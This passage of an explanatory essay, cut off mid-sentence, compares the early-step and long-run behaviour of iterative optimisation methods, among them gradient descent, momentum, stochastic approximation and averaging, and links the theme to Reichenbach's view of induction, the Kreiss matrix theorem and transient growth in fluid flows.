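# Transient and asymptotic behaviour in iterative optimisation

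## Iterative methods, their limits and what happens before the limit

An iterative method solves a problem by successive approximation. It starts with a guess and repeatedly applies a fixed rule to turn the current guess into a new one, until the user stops it. People use these methods when no formula gives the answer directly, or when the formula would take too long to evaluate. Training a neural network, the kind of adjustable mathematical model behind most current artificial intelligence, means running an iterative method on a very large scale.

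Each application of the rule is a *step*, or iteration, and the approximate solution after a given number of steps is an *iterate*. If the iterates approach a single point as the number of steps grows without bound, that point is their *limit*, and the method converges. Mathematicians have proved a great deal about limits and how fast iterates approach them. But users stop after finitely many steps and keep an iterate. The behaviour before the long-run pattern sets in is the *transient*, a word that electrical engineers also use for the interval between when a switch closes and when the circuit settles.

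### Gradient descent on a quadratic

To minimise a function $f$ is to find the point $w$ where its value is smallest. Gradient descent, the simplest iterative method for the job, uses the gradient $\nabla f(w)$, the vector that points in the direction of steepest ascent, and moves the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla f(w_t).$$

The positive number $\eta$ is the *step size*, called the learning rate in neural network training. A *fixed point* is a point that the rule leaves unchanged. For gradient descent, this is a point where the gradient is zero. If $f$ is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl), every such point is a global minimum, as Grosse notes in *A Toy Model*, the opening chapter of a University of Toronto course on neural network training.

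Gradient descent has an exact solution when $f$ is a quadratic, $f(w)=\tfrac12 w^{\top}Aw-b^{\top}w$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The bowl then has elliptical cross-sections. The eigenvectors of $A$ point along the axes of the ellipses, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along axis $i$. Write $x_i$ for the iterate's distance from the minimum along that axis. The gradient there is $\lambda_i x_i$, so one step replaces $x_i$ by $x_i-\eta\lambda_i x_i$, and after $t$ steps

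$$x_i(t) = (1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\,x_i(0).$$

No axis affects any other, and the error along each shrinks by its own factor, $1-\eta\lambda_i$.

*Why Momentum Really Works*, an article in the online journal *Distill*, illustrates this with three axes of curvature 1, 0.1 and 0.01. With $\eta=1$, the factors are 0, 0.9 and 0.99. If the initial error is 1 along each axis, the excess of $f$ over its minimum, $\tfrac12\sum\lambda_i x_i^2$, starts at 0.555. The first step eliminates the error along the steepest axis, which accounted for most of the excess, and leaves 0.045. After ten steps the excess is 0.010. By step 50 nearly all that remains lies along the flattest axis, and each further step removes only about 2 per cent of it. The excess therefore falls fast at first, then at a rate set by the slowest direction. Grosse's plot of a quadratic with ten curvatures, from 1 to 10, has the same shape.

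A larger step size would speed up convergence along the flattest axis, but the error along an axis shrinks only if its factor lies between −1 and 1, so $\eta\lambda_i$ must stay below 2 on every axis. As the step size grows, the steepest axis reaches this limit first. The difficulty of a problem therefore depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the *condition number* $\kappa$. The slowest factor is smallest when the step size is $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, and it then equals $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. With $\kappa=1$, a single step reaches the minimum. In the three-axis example, $\kappa=100$, the best step size is about 1.98, and the slowest factor improves from 0.99 to 0.980.

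The step size $\eta=1.98$ is "best" only for the asymptotic rate. At every step it overshoots the minimum along the steepest axis and keeps 98 per cent of its error there, whereas $\eta=1$ removes all of that error in one step. After ten steps the excess is 0.339, against 0.010 for $\eta=1$, and $\eta=1.98$ does not give the smaller excess until step 232. *Why Momentum Really Works* cautions that its recommended settings for momentum are also optimal only for the asymptotic rate.

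### Rates, bounds and a crossing

The *asymptotic rate* of a method is the factor that multiplies its error at each step in the long run, so smaller is better. For gradient descent on a quadratic, it is the largest $|1-\eta\lambda_i|$. Some problems have no useful rate of this kind. In *On the Effectiveness of the z-Transform Method in Quadratic Optimization*, Bach (2025) studies quadratics with infinitely many axes whose curvatures tend to zero, so no axis is the slowest and the error falls like a power of $t$ instead of by a constant factor.

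A *finite-time bound* is a guarantee on the error after a stated number of steps. Grosse proves one for functions that need not be quadratic but whose curvature stays between two positive numbers $m$ and $M$. If $\eta\le 1/M$, each step multiplies the excess by at most $1-\eta m$. This bound holds from the first step, but it can be very loose. In the three-axis example with $\eta=1$, it allows 99 per cent of the excess to remain after the first step, when only 8 per cent actually does.

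According to Bach, asymptotic analysis makes algorithms easy to compare but does not bound the error at any particular step. Finite-time bounds do, but comparing two of them does not always show which method is better, since the method with the worse bound may still have the smaller error.

Convergence guarantees often bound the error after $t$ iterations by $c\,\rho^t$, where $\rho$ is the asymptotic rate and $c$ is a constant. Abdelsamed, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesis of the Transient Behaviour of Optimization Algorithms* that $c$ is generally unknown, can be large, and strongly influences the error over a short run. For example, if method A has error $0.99^t$ and method B has error $50\times0.95^t$, A has the smaller error through iteration 94, even though B has the faster asymptotic rate.

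| Step | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 29.9 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 3.85 |
| 95 | 0.385 | 0.383 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.0018 |

B has the better asymptotic rate, but its error is larger than A's until about step 95. A is therefore the better choice for a run of 50 steps, where it ends with an error of about 0.6 instead of 3.8. By step 200, B's error is about 76 times smaller than A's, so B is better for a run of that length. If $50\times0.95^t$ is only an upper bound on B's error, and the starting error is 1, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement on the initial guess before step 77.

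### Momentum, random samples and two kinds of loss

The usual remedy for a large condition number is momentum. Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, introduced the heavy-ball method, which, as Davenport and Romberg explain in their Georgia Tech course notes, adds a little of the last step to the new one. Nesterov's accelerated method, from 1983, does this too, but takes the gradient at a point slightly further along the direction of travel. Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović (2021), in *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms*, cover both with one formula, here in the notation used above:

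$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\beta(w_t-w_{t-1})-\eta\,\nabla f\big(w_t+\gamma(w_t-w_{t-1})\big).$$

This is gradient descent when $\beta=\gamma=0$, the heavy ball method when $\gamma=0$, and Nesterov's method when $\gamma=\beta$. On a quadratic, the best heavy-ball settings improve the asymptotic rate from $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ to $(\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)$. For $\kappa=100$, the rate drops from 0.980 to 0.818, so in the long run a tenfold reduction of the error takes about 12 steps instead of 115, though the error may grow before it shrinks.

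In machine learning, $f$ is usually the *training loss*, the mean error of a model over the $n$ examples used to fit it. Each step of ordinary gradient descent requires a pass through all $n$ examples. Stochastic gradient descent instead computes the gradient on one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, so each step takes far less computation but is much noisier.

Noise in stochastic gradients also produces a crossing, in which the method that leads early later falls behind. In *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) compared stochastic gradient descent with a method that uses all the data at every step, on a standard classification task. The stochastic method, with a step size chosen by trying several, was far ahead over the first ten passes through the data. It improved quickly, then slowed drastically after a pass or two. The paper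 adds that the full-data method would overtake it in a longer run and reach a lower training loss.

They explain the slowdown with an example from Dimitri Bertsekas. Each training example has its own quadratic, and the minima of these quadratics are evenly spread between −1 and 1, so their average has its minimum at 0. Far to the left of −1, a step based on any example leads to the right, but between −1 and 1, a step based on one random example may well lead away from 0. With a fixed step size, the iterates keep jittering in that region, so convergence requires step sizes that shrink over time.

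Which method is faster depends on how much accuracy the user wants, and the theory gives a rough estimate of the accuracy beyond which the full-data method is faster. On suitably curved problems with $n$ examples, the work needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum grows like $n\log(1/\epsilon)$ for the full-data method and like $1/\epsilon$ for the stochastic method, regardless of $n$. Ignoring constants, with a million examples these figures are 4.6 million and 100 for $\epsilon=0.01$, and 21 million and a billion for $\epsilon=10^{-9}$.

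*Test loss* is the mean error over examples not used in fitting. It estimates how well the model will do on new data, which is normally what its users care about. A lower training loss does not always bring a lower test loss, so the minimum of the training loss, which a convergent method approaches, may not be the best available model.

### Why a limit does not depend on the early steps

According to Stony Brook University's *More on Limits*, a sequence converges to $L$ exactly when, for every $\epsilon>0$, all but finitely many of its terms lie within $\epsilon$ of $L$. Replacing the first million terms with any other values adds at most a million terms outside that interval, so the number outside is still finite and the sequence still converges to $L$. The long-run factor per step is unchanged for the same reason. Two methods can therefore have the same limit and asymptotic rate but behave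 entirely differently for as many steps as a user will ever run.

This is true of a fixed sequence of numbers, but a running method computes each iterate from the ones before, so a change at step 10 alters everything that follows. On a quadratic with positive curvature along every axis, the change does not affect the limit, because there is only one minimum.

When the objective has flat directions, the limit can depend on the starting point and on what happens during the run. Let $f(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12 w_1^2$, whose minima form the line $w_1=0$. Gradient descent from $(3,5)$ converges to $(0,5)$, since the gradient along the second coordinate is always zero. Changing the second coordinate to 7 at step 10 makes the run converge to $(0,7)$ instead. Grosse shows that gradient descent on any such quadratic converges to the minimum closest to its starting point, and says that a main reason to study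 the course of training is that the final answer depends on it.

### Three claims about transients

People who say that the transient "matters" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the transient is large, so the early error is much bigger than the asymptotic rate alone would suggest. Method B has a large transient because of its factor of 50. This transient is also fairly short and does not affect where B ends up.

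The transient phase can be long even when the error falls at every step and there is only one minimum. Suppose that the error has two parts, $1000\times0.999^t$ along one axis and $0.9999^t$ along another. The faster-shrinking part remains the larger one for about 7,700 steps. An observer who measured the rate at step 3,000 would find that the error was falling by about 0.1 per cent per step, and could mistake this for the asymptotic rate, which is about ten times slower.

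Or they may mean that the transient determines which limit the method reaches, as the nudge in the valley did. This only requires a problem with more than one possible end point, and it can happen even when the error is small and the transient is short.

There are three main views on how much the early steps should matter in choosing a method. Some people judge a method by where its iterates end up and at what asymptotic rate. Bach does this, arguing that asymptotic results give more precise scaling laws than worst-case bounds do. Others judge a method by its early steps. Abdelsamed and colleagues consider controllers that must solve an optimisation problem within a fixed sampling interval, with time for only a few steps. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, hold that for deep networks the "transient phase" is longer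 and more important than the final approach. Still others use *early stopping*, deliberately stopping before the limit because an earlier iterate serves them better. Bottou and colleagues describe this as popular in practice, with the training time as one more setting to tune.

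## The case for judging a method by its limit

The ranking of two methods at a fixed step may change with the choice of step, starting point or settings. Long-run behaviour depends on fewer such choices. People who judge a method by its limit and asymptotic rate also argue that long-run results describe the error more accurately than bounds that hold at every step.

### Exact formulas in place of worst cases

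Bach supports the claim about accuracy with *asymptotic equivalents*, simple formulas whose ratio to the true error tends to 1. Consider again a quadratic with infinitely many axes. Suppose that the curvature along axis $i$ is $L/i^{\alpha}$ and that the squared initial error along it is $\Delta^2/i^{\beta}$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the excess of $f$ over its minimum is then equivalent to

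$$\frac{C}{t^{\omega}},\qquad \omega = 1+\frac{\beta-1}{\alpha},$$

with a constant $C$ that Bach gives explicitly.

With $L=\Delta=1$, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=3$ and a step size of 1, the formula is $1/(16t^2)$. At step 10 it gives 0.00063, and the true excess is 0.00054. The usual worst-case bound, which falls like $1/t$, gives 0.060, more than a hundred times too much. By step 1,000 the bound is nearly ten thousand times too large. It is loose because it must hold for every starting error of the same total size, including the least favourable one.

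Equivalents also make it easy to compare methods. For a version of Nesterov's method whose momentum grows during the run, Bach's formula on the same problem is $1/(8t^3)$. At step 1,000, this is 500 times smaller than the value for gradient descent. Upper bounds for the two methods could not establish that ratio.

Long-run results are not always independent of the starting point. On a quadratic with finitely many axes, the asymptotic rate is the same from every start that has some error along the slowest axis. In Bach's setting, though, the exponent depends on $\beta$, which describes how the initial error is spread over the axes. The finer details of the spread do not matter, since Bach shows that if the individual errors vary randomly around the same power law, the same formula holds with a probability that tends to 1.

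Some methods have no such formula. When $\omega\ge 1$, the corresponding version of the heavy-ball method keeps oscillating around its general trend, and Bach treats it as a counterexample to the technique. Even when an equivalent exists, it does not give the step from which it is accurate. The check at step 10 above required the true excess, which a user usually cannot compute for a real problem.

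### Convergence from any starting point

A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, so every method that converges to a minimum ends at the same point, and a long enough run makes up for a poor start. This is useful only if the run approaches a limit and that limit is a good solution. On some noisy problems the limit is not a good solution, and it is doubtful that runs approach a limit for neural networks whose gradients never vanish.

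Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, extended this kind of guarantee to noisy observations. In their problem an experimenter chooses a level $x$, such as the dose of a drug, and observes a response $y$ whose mean $M(x)$ is unknown. The aim is to find the level $\theta$ at which the mean response equals a target $q$. Their rule raises the level after a response below the target and lowers it after one above:

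$$x_{n+1}=x_n+a_n\,(q-y_n).$$

If $y_n$ is a noisy gradient and $q=0$, this is stochastic gradient descent with step size $a_n$. The standard conditions on the step sizes are

$$\sum_{n} a_n=\infty,\qquad \sum_{n} a_n^2<\infty.$$

The first condition lets the steps add up to any distance, so no starting point is too far away. The second keeps the total effect of the noise finite, because the noise at step $n$ adds an amount proportional to $a_n^2$ to the expected squared error. Step sizes of $1/n$ satisfy both. A constant step size violates the second, which causes the jitter in Bertsekas's example. Step sizes of $1/n^2$ violate the first, so the iterates may stop short of the solution.

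In the proof, the expected squared error gains a noise term of order $a_n^2$ at each step and loses $2a_nd_n$, where $d_n\ge0$ measures the average pull towards $\theta$. The gains have a finite sum and the error cannot become negative, so the losses have a finite sum too. Since the $a_n$ add up to infinity, the pull must become arbitrarily weak at some steps. Under Robbins and Monro's assumptions about $M$, that can happen only if the expected squared error tends to zero.

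Both conditions concern only the tail of the sequence, so the theorem would still apply if the first billion step sizes were a trillion times smaller. Robbins and Monro did not claim that their procedure was efficient. They wrote that speed of convergence and ease of computation determine the practical utility of iterative methods in general.

Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, give an example with no noise. They minimise $x^2/10$ from $x=1$ with step size $1/j$ at step $j$. The gradient is $x/5$, so each step multiplies $x$ by $1-1/(5j)$. The iterates converge to 0, but only like $j^{-1/5}$, so halving $x$ takes 32 times as many steps. After a billion steps $x$ is still about 0.0136. (The paper prints "greater than 0.015", which is a slip, since its own lower bound, $0.8\,j^{-1/5}$, gives 0.0127.) With step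 size $5/j$, the first step lands exactly on the minimum.

The step sizes $1/j$ would suit a curvature of 1, but the curvature here is 0.2. A user who overestimates the curvature fivefold can therefore take a billion steps without solving a problem that could be solved in one. On $x^4$, which has no curvature at its minimum, the same step sizes do even worse. Nemirovski and colleagues' lower bound implies that, starting from $x=1/6$, more than a fifth of the initial error remains after a billion steps.

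The example is a little less damning than it looks. The error in $x$ is 0.0136, but the function value has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.00002, which may be good enough. More importantly, the exponent $1/5$ is itself an asymptotic result, so anyone who had worked out the rate as well as the limit would have rejected these step sizes. The example is a strong argument against recommending a method merely because it converges, but a much weaker one against asymptotic analysis.

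### Averaging and the smallest possible variance

Polyak–Ruppert averaging makes an iterative method much less sensitive to the choice of step size. The user takes longer steps, with sizes proportional to $n^{-a}$ for some $a$ between $1/2$ and 1, and reports the mean of all the iterates. The long steps bring the iterates near the minimum quickly, and averaging cancels much of the jitter in the iterates.

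The theory of this method is probably the best advertisement for the asymptotic view. According to *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026), Polyak and Juditsky showed that $\sqrt n$ times the error of the average tends to a normal distribution with the optimal covariance. *Estimation of Systemic Shortfall Risk Measure using Stochastic Algorithms* (2022), which applies averaging to a problem in finance, gives that covariance as

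$$V=A^{-1}\Sigma\,(A^{-1})^{\top}.$$

For a minimisation problem, $A$ is the matrix of curvatures at the minimum and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient noise. In one dimension, with curvature $c$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is therefore about $\sigma^2/(c^2n)$.

This variance attains the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators, as *Optimal non-asymptotic bound of the Ruppert-Polyak averaging without strong convexity* (2017) notes. The user can reach it without knowing the curvature. *Transport-entropy inequalities and deviation estimates for stochastic approximation schemes* (2013) points out that the optimal rate comes "for free", with no condition on the constants in the step sizes.

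In a finite run, though, the average still includes the early iterates. Minimising $x^2/10$ from $x=1$ without noise, with step sizes $j^{-0.6}$, gives an iterate of about three billionths after 10,000 steps but an average of about 0.003. That average is much better than the 0.136 reached with step sizes of $1/j$ after the same number of steps, but with no noise to cancel, averaging only makes the result worse.

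Convergence to the normal distribution can also be slow. *Gaussian Approximation in Wasserstein-p* (2026) proves that for each $a$ there is a one-dimensional problem on which the distance between the true distribution of the scaled error and its normal limit is at least a constant times

$$n^{1/2-a}+n^{a-1}.$$

The best compromise is $a=3/4$, where both terms equal $n^{-1/4}$. On such a problem, getting ten times closer to the limiting distribution takes at least about 10,000 times as many steps.

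A method with optimal variance in the limit can still make rare large errors before reaching it. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026) finds that averaging the iterates can make very large errors more likely than they are for the last iterate, especially when a random update sometimes pushes points apart instead of drawing them together. According to the paper, averaging may be undesirable in that case.

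Finite-time analysis can recover some of what the limit theorem leaves out. *Optimal non-asymptotic bound* aims to bound the mean squared error at each step, with the limiting variance as the leading term. Nemirovski and colleagues give up the optimal rate instead. They fix the number of steps $N$ in advance, use a constant step size proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, and average the iterates. The expected excess is then at most $DM/\sqrt N$, where $D$ is the largest distance from the start to any point of the permitted region and $M$ bounds the typical size of the noisy gradients. A step size five times too large or too small makes this guarantee at most five times worse, whereas the same mistake was disastrous for the step sizes $1/j$. However, on well-curved problems the error falls like $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N$.

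### Which solution the limit favours

When a problem has many solutions, the limit shows which one a method selects. A linear classifier is a vector $w$ that puts an example $x$ in one class if $w^{\top}x$ is positive and in the other if it is negative. If some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, the data are *separable*, and infinitely many other vectors also classify them correctly. The *margin* is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. If the margin is large, a new example can differ slightly from a training example and still fall on the same side of the boundary.

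Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to the classifier with the largest possible margin, although the loss contains no term for the margin. They used the logistic loss and similar functions. For an example in the first class, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-w^{\top}x})$. Once $w$ classifies everything correctly, making it longer always lowers this loss, so the iterates grow without bound and only their direction has a limit. They behave as

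$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction and, for almost all datasets, $\rho(t)$ stays bounded.

The exponential in the loss explains why. Each example has a weight of about $e^{-w^{\top}x}$ in the gradient. If $w^{\top}x$ is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. As $w$ grows, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly outweigh the rest, and $w$ turns towards a combination of them, which is the maximum-margin direction. The contribution of the starting point stays bounded while $\log t$ grows, so its share of $w$ tends to zero. The result holds for every starting point and every sufficiently small step size, whereas the limit in the valley depended on the starting point.

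The choice of method matters. Soudry and colleagues also trained a classifier on a small dataset with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size separately for each coordinate. Adam and gradient descent both classified every training example correctly, so comparing their training errors would have shown no difference. But after two million passes through the data, Adam had not approached the maximum-margin direction.

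The weakness of the result is that convergence is slow, with the gap between the current margin and the largest one shrinking like $1/\log t$. Since $\log 10^8$ is twice $\log 10^4$, the gap at step 10,000 takes until about step 100 million to halve. The training loss falls like $1/t$, so it drops about 10,000-fold over the same interval. Reducing the gap to a tenth would take until about step $10^{40}$. The influence of the starting point fades just as slowly as the gap.

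Soudry and colleagues argue that this slow improvement helps explain why training can remain useful after the training loss has become tiny. They trained a convolutional neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Between epochs 50 and 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 9.1 per cent. By epoch 4,000 it had fallen only to 8.9 per cent, while the training loss had dropped from 0.002 at epoch 400 to 0.00003. The later improvement fits the theory, but the main theorem covers linear classifiers, and the experiment did not isolate the margin as the cause.

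The limit can still guide the design of a faster method. Soudry and colleagues report that, in later work on the exponential loss, rescaling the gradient at each step makes the margin gap shrink like $\log t/\sqrt t$. That expression falls about 50-fold from step $10^4$ to step $10^8$, while the $1/\log t$ rate of ordinary gradient descent only halves.

### What convergence implies about a finite beginning

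Philosophers have had much the same dispute about induction. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted David Hume's conclusion that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past, but argued that we have good practical reasons to use induction anyway. He compared our position to that of a patient who will die without an operation, even though the operation may fail.

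Reichenbach's "straight rule" uses the frequency observed so far to estimate the long-run frequency. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimate is 0.6. If the frequency has a limit, the rule's estimates converge to it by definition, so the rule can find the long-run frequency if any rule can.

The philosopher Cory Juhl sets out a central objection, which is that far too many other rules also converge. A rule that gives 0.9 as its estimate for the first trillion tosses and follows the observed frequency afterwards has the same limit as the straight rule. Any finite record of estimates, however bad, is compatible with convergence. Juhl considers also requiring a rule to get to the truth as fast as possible. Optimisation theorists do something similar when they add a rate to a proof of convergence.

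In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, Reichenbach concedes that we cannot say how many observations we need before the frequency stays within a given distance of its limit. He defends infinite sequences as an idealisation, like the points and widthless lines of geometry. For applications he substitutes a "practical limit", which a sequence has if it shows convergence within a number of observations that people can make. This definition excludes sequences that converge too late for anyone to notice, and it includes sequences that settle down during the observations but diverge afterwards.

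That seems the right reply, but it concedes a lot to the other side, because the practical limit is a property of finite stretches. As Reichenbach says, it also leaves the problem of prediction unsolved, since people want to know the value before they have seen the whole sequence, even when the sequence is finite. Kelly reports in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* that Reichenbach's defence of induction has almost no following among philosophers today, although it inspired learning theory, the mathematical study of which methods of inference can find the truth.

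The problem also arises in the statistical theory of large samples. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT or Sample Size*, quotes Lucien Le Cam's 1986 remark that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer gives the example of an estimator that equals 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion and the standard maximum-likelihood estimate otherwise. The usual theory does not distinguish this estimator from the standard one.

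Le Cam still let $n$ tend to infinity because, he wrote, the finite-sample bounds he could obtain were often too crude to be useful. He urged readers to treat the results as approximations and check them on the case at hand. Geyer does this check by simulation. In an example from animal breeding, the large-sample approximation needed correction for 500 related animals, but simulation could not improve on it for 2,000. For an iterative method, the equivalent check is a set of trial runs of the intended length.

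### A limit in the size of the problem

A limit can also mislead when it is taken in a quantity other than the number of steps. *On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms for Hard Optimization Problems* (Umar, Barbier and colleagues, 2026) studies the search for large independent sets in random networks. An independent set is a group of nodes with no direct links between them, and finding the largest one is computationally hard. A simple greedy procedure goes through the nodes in arbitrary order and adds each one that has no link to those already chosen. As the mean number of links per node, $\lambda$, tends to infinity, the sets it finds approach half the size of the largest, and no known efficient algorithm beats that fraction by a fixed margin. An engineer judging by this limit would see no reason to use a more sophisticated algorithm.

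Umar and colleagues ran a greedy search that always picks the node with the fewest remaining neighbours, on networks of 100,000 nodes with $\lambda$ from 10 to 1,000. It scored about 0.64, compared with a limiting value of 0.5. A cruder version, which ranks the nodes once at the start, also stayed above 0.5. Its relative advantage over the limiting value shrinks roughly like $\lambda^{-0.42}$, so almost two fifths of the advantage remains when the number of links per node increases tenfold.

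The figure of 0.64 is an approximate share of the best possible result. The researchers could not compute the largest independent sets, so they divided by $2n\ln(\lambda)/\lambda$, an approximation that is accurate only for large $\lambda$. This divisor does not affect the comparison between algorithms on the same networks or the algorithms' advantage over the simple procedure's predicted size, $n\ln(\lambda)/\lambda$, though that formula is also accurate only for large $\lambda$.

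In the same study, Umar and colleagues also derived the size of the sets that the cruder search finds as the number of nodes tends to infinity with the distribution of links per node held fixed. The prediction closely matched their simulations with 100,000 nodes. For a network of that size with 100 links per node, the limit in the number of nodes is a good guide to the search's performance, but the limit in the number of links is a poor one.

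## Convergent methods whose error grows first

A method can converge from every starting point, at a good asymptotic rate, and still move its iterates away from the solution before bringing them closer. This temporary increase in the error is called *transient growth*. It never occurs in gradient descent on a quadratic, but it often occurs in methods with momentum and in methods where one set of variables drives another.

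### What eigenvalues leave out

On a quadratic, each step of these methods multiplies the error by a fixed matrix $M$, so after $t$ steps the error is $z_t=M^tz_0$. For gradient descent, $z$ is the distance from the minimum along each axis. For a momentum method, $z$ contains two successive errors, because the next iterate depends on both.

If $v$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, an initial error $v$ becomes $\lambda^t v$ after $t$ iterations. If every eigenvalue, real or complex, has absolute value below 1, $M^t$ tends to zero and the method converges. The largest absolute value, the *spectral radius* $\rho$, is the asymptotic rate. Before the error starts to decay, its size also depends on the angles between the eigenvectors, which the eigenvalues do not determine.

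A matrix is *normal* if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. For a normal matrix, any starting error splits into perpendicular pieces that each shrink, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total error shrinks too. The largest possible ratio of the error at step $t$ to the initial error, written $\|M^t\|$, is then exactly $\rho^t$. The matrix for gradient descent on a quadratic is symmetric and therefore normal.

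Here is a matrix that is not normal:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&1\\0&0.85\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose each step multiplies the error by the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}0.95 & 1\\ 0 & 0.85\end{pmatrix}$. Its eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.85, and the corresponding eigenvectors, $(1,0)$ and $(10,-1)$, are less than six degrees apart. The starting error $(0,1)$ has length 1 and equals $10\,(1,0)-(10,-1)$, the difference of two vectors about ten times as long that almost cancel. After ten steps the first vector has shrunk to 60 per cent of its length and the second to 20 per cent, so they no longer nearly cancel and the error has grown to length 4.0.

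If the two eigenvalues coincide, the eigenvectors merge into one and the matrix becomes a *Jordan block*, whose powers have a simple form:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho&1\\0&\rho\end{pmatrix}^{t}=\begin{pmatrix}\rho^{t}&t\rho^{t-1}\\0&\rho^{t}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The factor $t$ appears because the second component adds to the first at every step. After $t$ steps there have been $t$ such additions, each multiplied by $\rho$ a total of $t-1$ times in one component or the other. Going from $t$ to $t+1$ multiplies the entry $t\rho^{t-1}$ by $\rho(t+1)/t$, so the entry grows while $t<\rho/(1-\rho)$. For $\rho=0.9$ it rises to 3.87 at steps 9 and 10 and drops below 1 at step 35. For $\rho=0.99$ it reaches 37 at around step 100. The peak is roughly $1/(e(1-\rho))$, so a Jordan block that decays slowly also has a high peak.

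### The Kreiss matrix theorem

The Kreiss matrix theorem gives bounds on the peak for any matrix. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, states it for an $n\times n$ matrix as

$$K(M)\;\le\;\sup_{t\ge0}\|M^t\|\;\le\;e\,n\,K(M),\qquad K(M)=\sup_{|z|>1}(|z|-1)\,\|(zI-M)^{-1}\|.$$

The Kreiss constant $K(M)$ can also be defined, more intuitively, as the largest possible ratio between an eigenvalue's distance outside the unit circle and the size $\varepsilon$ of the change to the matrix that moved it there. A change of size $\varepsilon$ never moves the eigenvalues of a normal matrix by more than $\varepsilon$, so a convergent method with a normal matrix has $K=1$. By the theorem, the error must grow at some point if a small change to the matrix could push an eigenvalue outside the unit circle by much more than the size of the change.

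The upper bound is much less informative in high dimensions. Heinz-Otto Kreiss's original 1962 version was far looser, and Mitchell counts at least nine improvements before the factor reached $en$ in 1991. *Operators with small Kreiss constants* (Chalmoukis, Tsikalas and Yakubovich, 2025) shows that some dependence on $n$ is unavoidable. Even if $K$ is fixed just above 1, the largest possible peak grows faster with $n$ than any power of $\log n$.

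Momentum methods on a quadratic largely avoid this problem because they act on each axis separately. A quadratic with a million variables splits into a million $2\times2$ matrices, so the factor is only $2e\approx5.4$.

### Fluid flows that eigenvalues called stable

The best-known case of misleading eigenvalues comes from fluid dynamics. Smooth flow becomes turbulent when the Reynolds number $R$, which measures speed and channel width relative to viscosity, is high enough. Researchers traditionally tried to predict this change by linearising the equations around the smooth flow and looking for an eigenvalue corresponding to a growing disturbance.

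For flow between two fixed plates, eigenvalue analysis predicts instability from a Reynolds number of $R=5772$, but experimenters have seen turbulence from about 1,000. For flow between plates that slide past each other, it predicts stability at every Reynolds number, but experimenters have seen turbulence from about 350. In *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (1993), Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues traced these failures to the non-normality of the linearised equations. Eigenvalue analysis gives the right answer for a fluid heated from below and for a fluid between a rotating inner cylinder and a fixed outer one, and in both cases the linearised equations are normal.

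They calculated that a single disturbance can grow by a factor of about $R/29$ between sliding plates and $R/72$ between fixed ones. At the Reynolds numbers where turbulence appears, these factors are 12 and 14. Their more famous figure, amplification of the order of $10^5$, is for continuous forcing, such as vibration in the apparatus. Between fixed plates at $R=5000$, continuous forcing can produce a response about 83,000 times as strong, whereas a single disturbance grows at most 70-fold.

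A disturbance that grows 70-fold still dies away if the equations are linear, so turbulence also needs a nonlinear effect. Trefethen and colleagues illustrated this with a two-variable model that includes a nonlinear term, which turns the disturbance without lengthening it. The linear part gives at most 6.3-fold growth when $R=25$. But the nonlinear term turns some of the grown disturbance back into the direction that grows, so any disturbance that starts above 0.00042 in their example settles at a size of about 1. Doubling $R$ doubles the linear growth and divides this threshold by eight.

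In this model, temporary growth determines which of two end states the system reaches, although the eigenvalues imply that every small disturbance will vanish. Trefethen and colleagues only conjectured that real flows work the same way. Fluid dynamicists have since taken up the idea, and *Data-Driven Transient Growth Analysis* (Kai, Frame and Towne, 2025) describes transient growth as important in the transition to turbulence of many flows of this type.

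### Why the fastest momentum settings overshoot

On an axis of curvature $\lambda$, the heavy-ball method computes

$$x_{t+1}=(1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,x_t-\beta\,x_{t-1},$$

and its two eigenvalues are the roots of $\mu^2-(1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\mu+\beta=0$. Their product is $\beta$. When they are complex, both have absolute value $\sqrt\beta$, so reducing $\beta$ speeds up convergence. If $\beta$ is too small, however, the roots on the flattest or the steepest axis become two different real numbers, and one of them is larger than $\sqrt\beta$. The best settings are those at which the roots on these two axes have just met. Tuning the method for the best asymptotic rate therefore produces double eigenvalues, $\rho$ on the flattest axis and $-\rho$ on the steepest, and with them the factor $t$ of a Jordan block.

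With a double eigenvalue $\rho$, the error is

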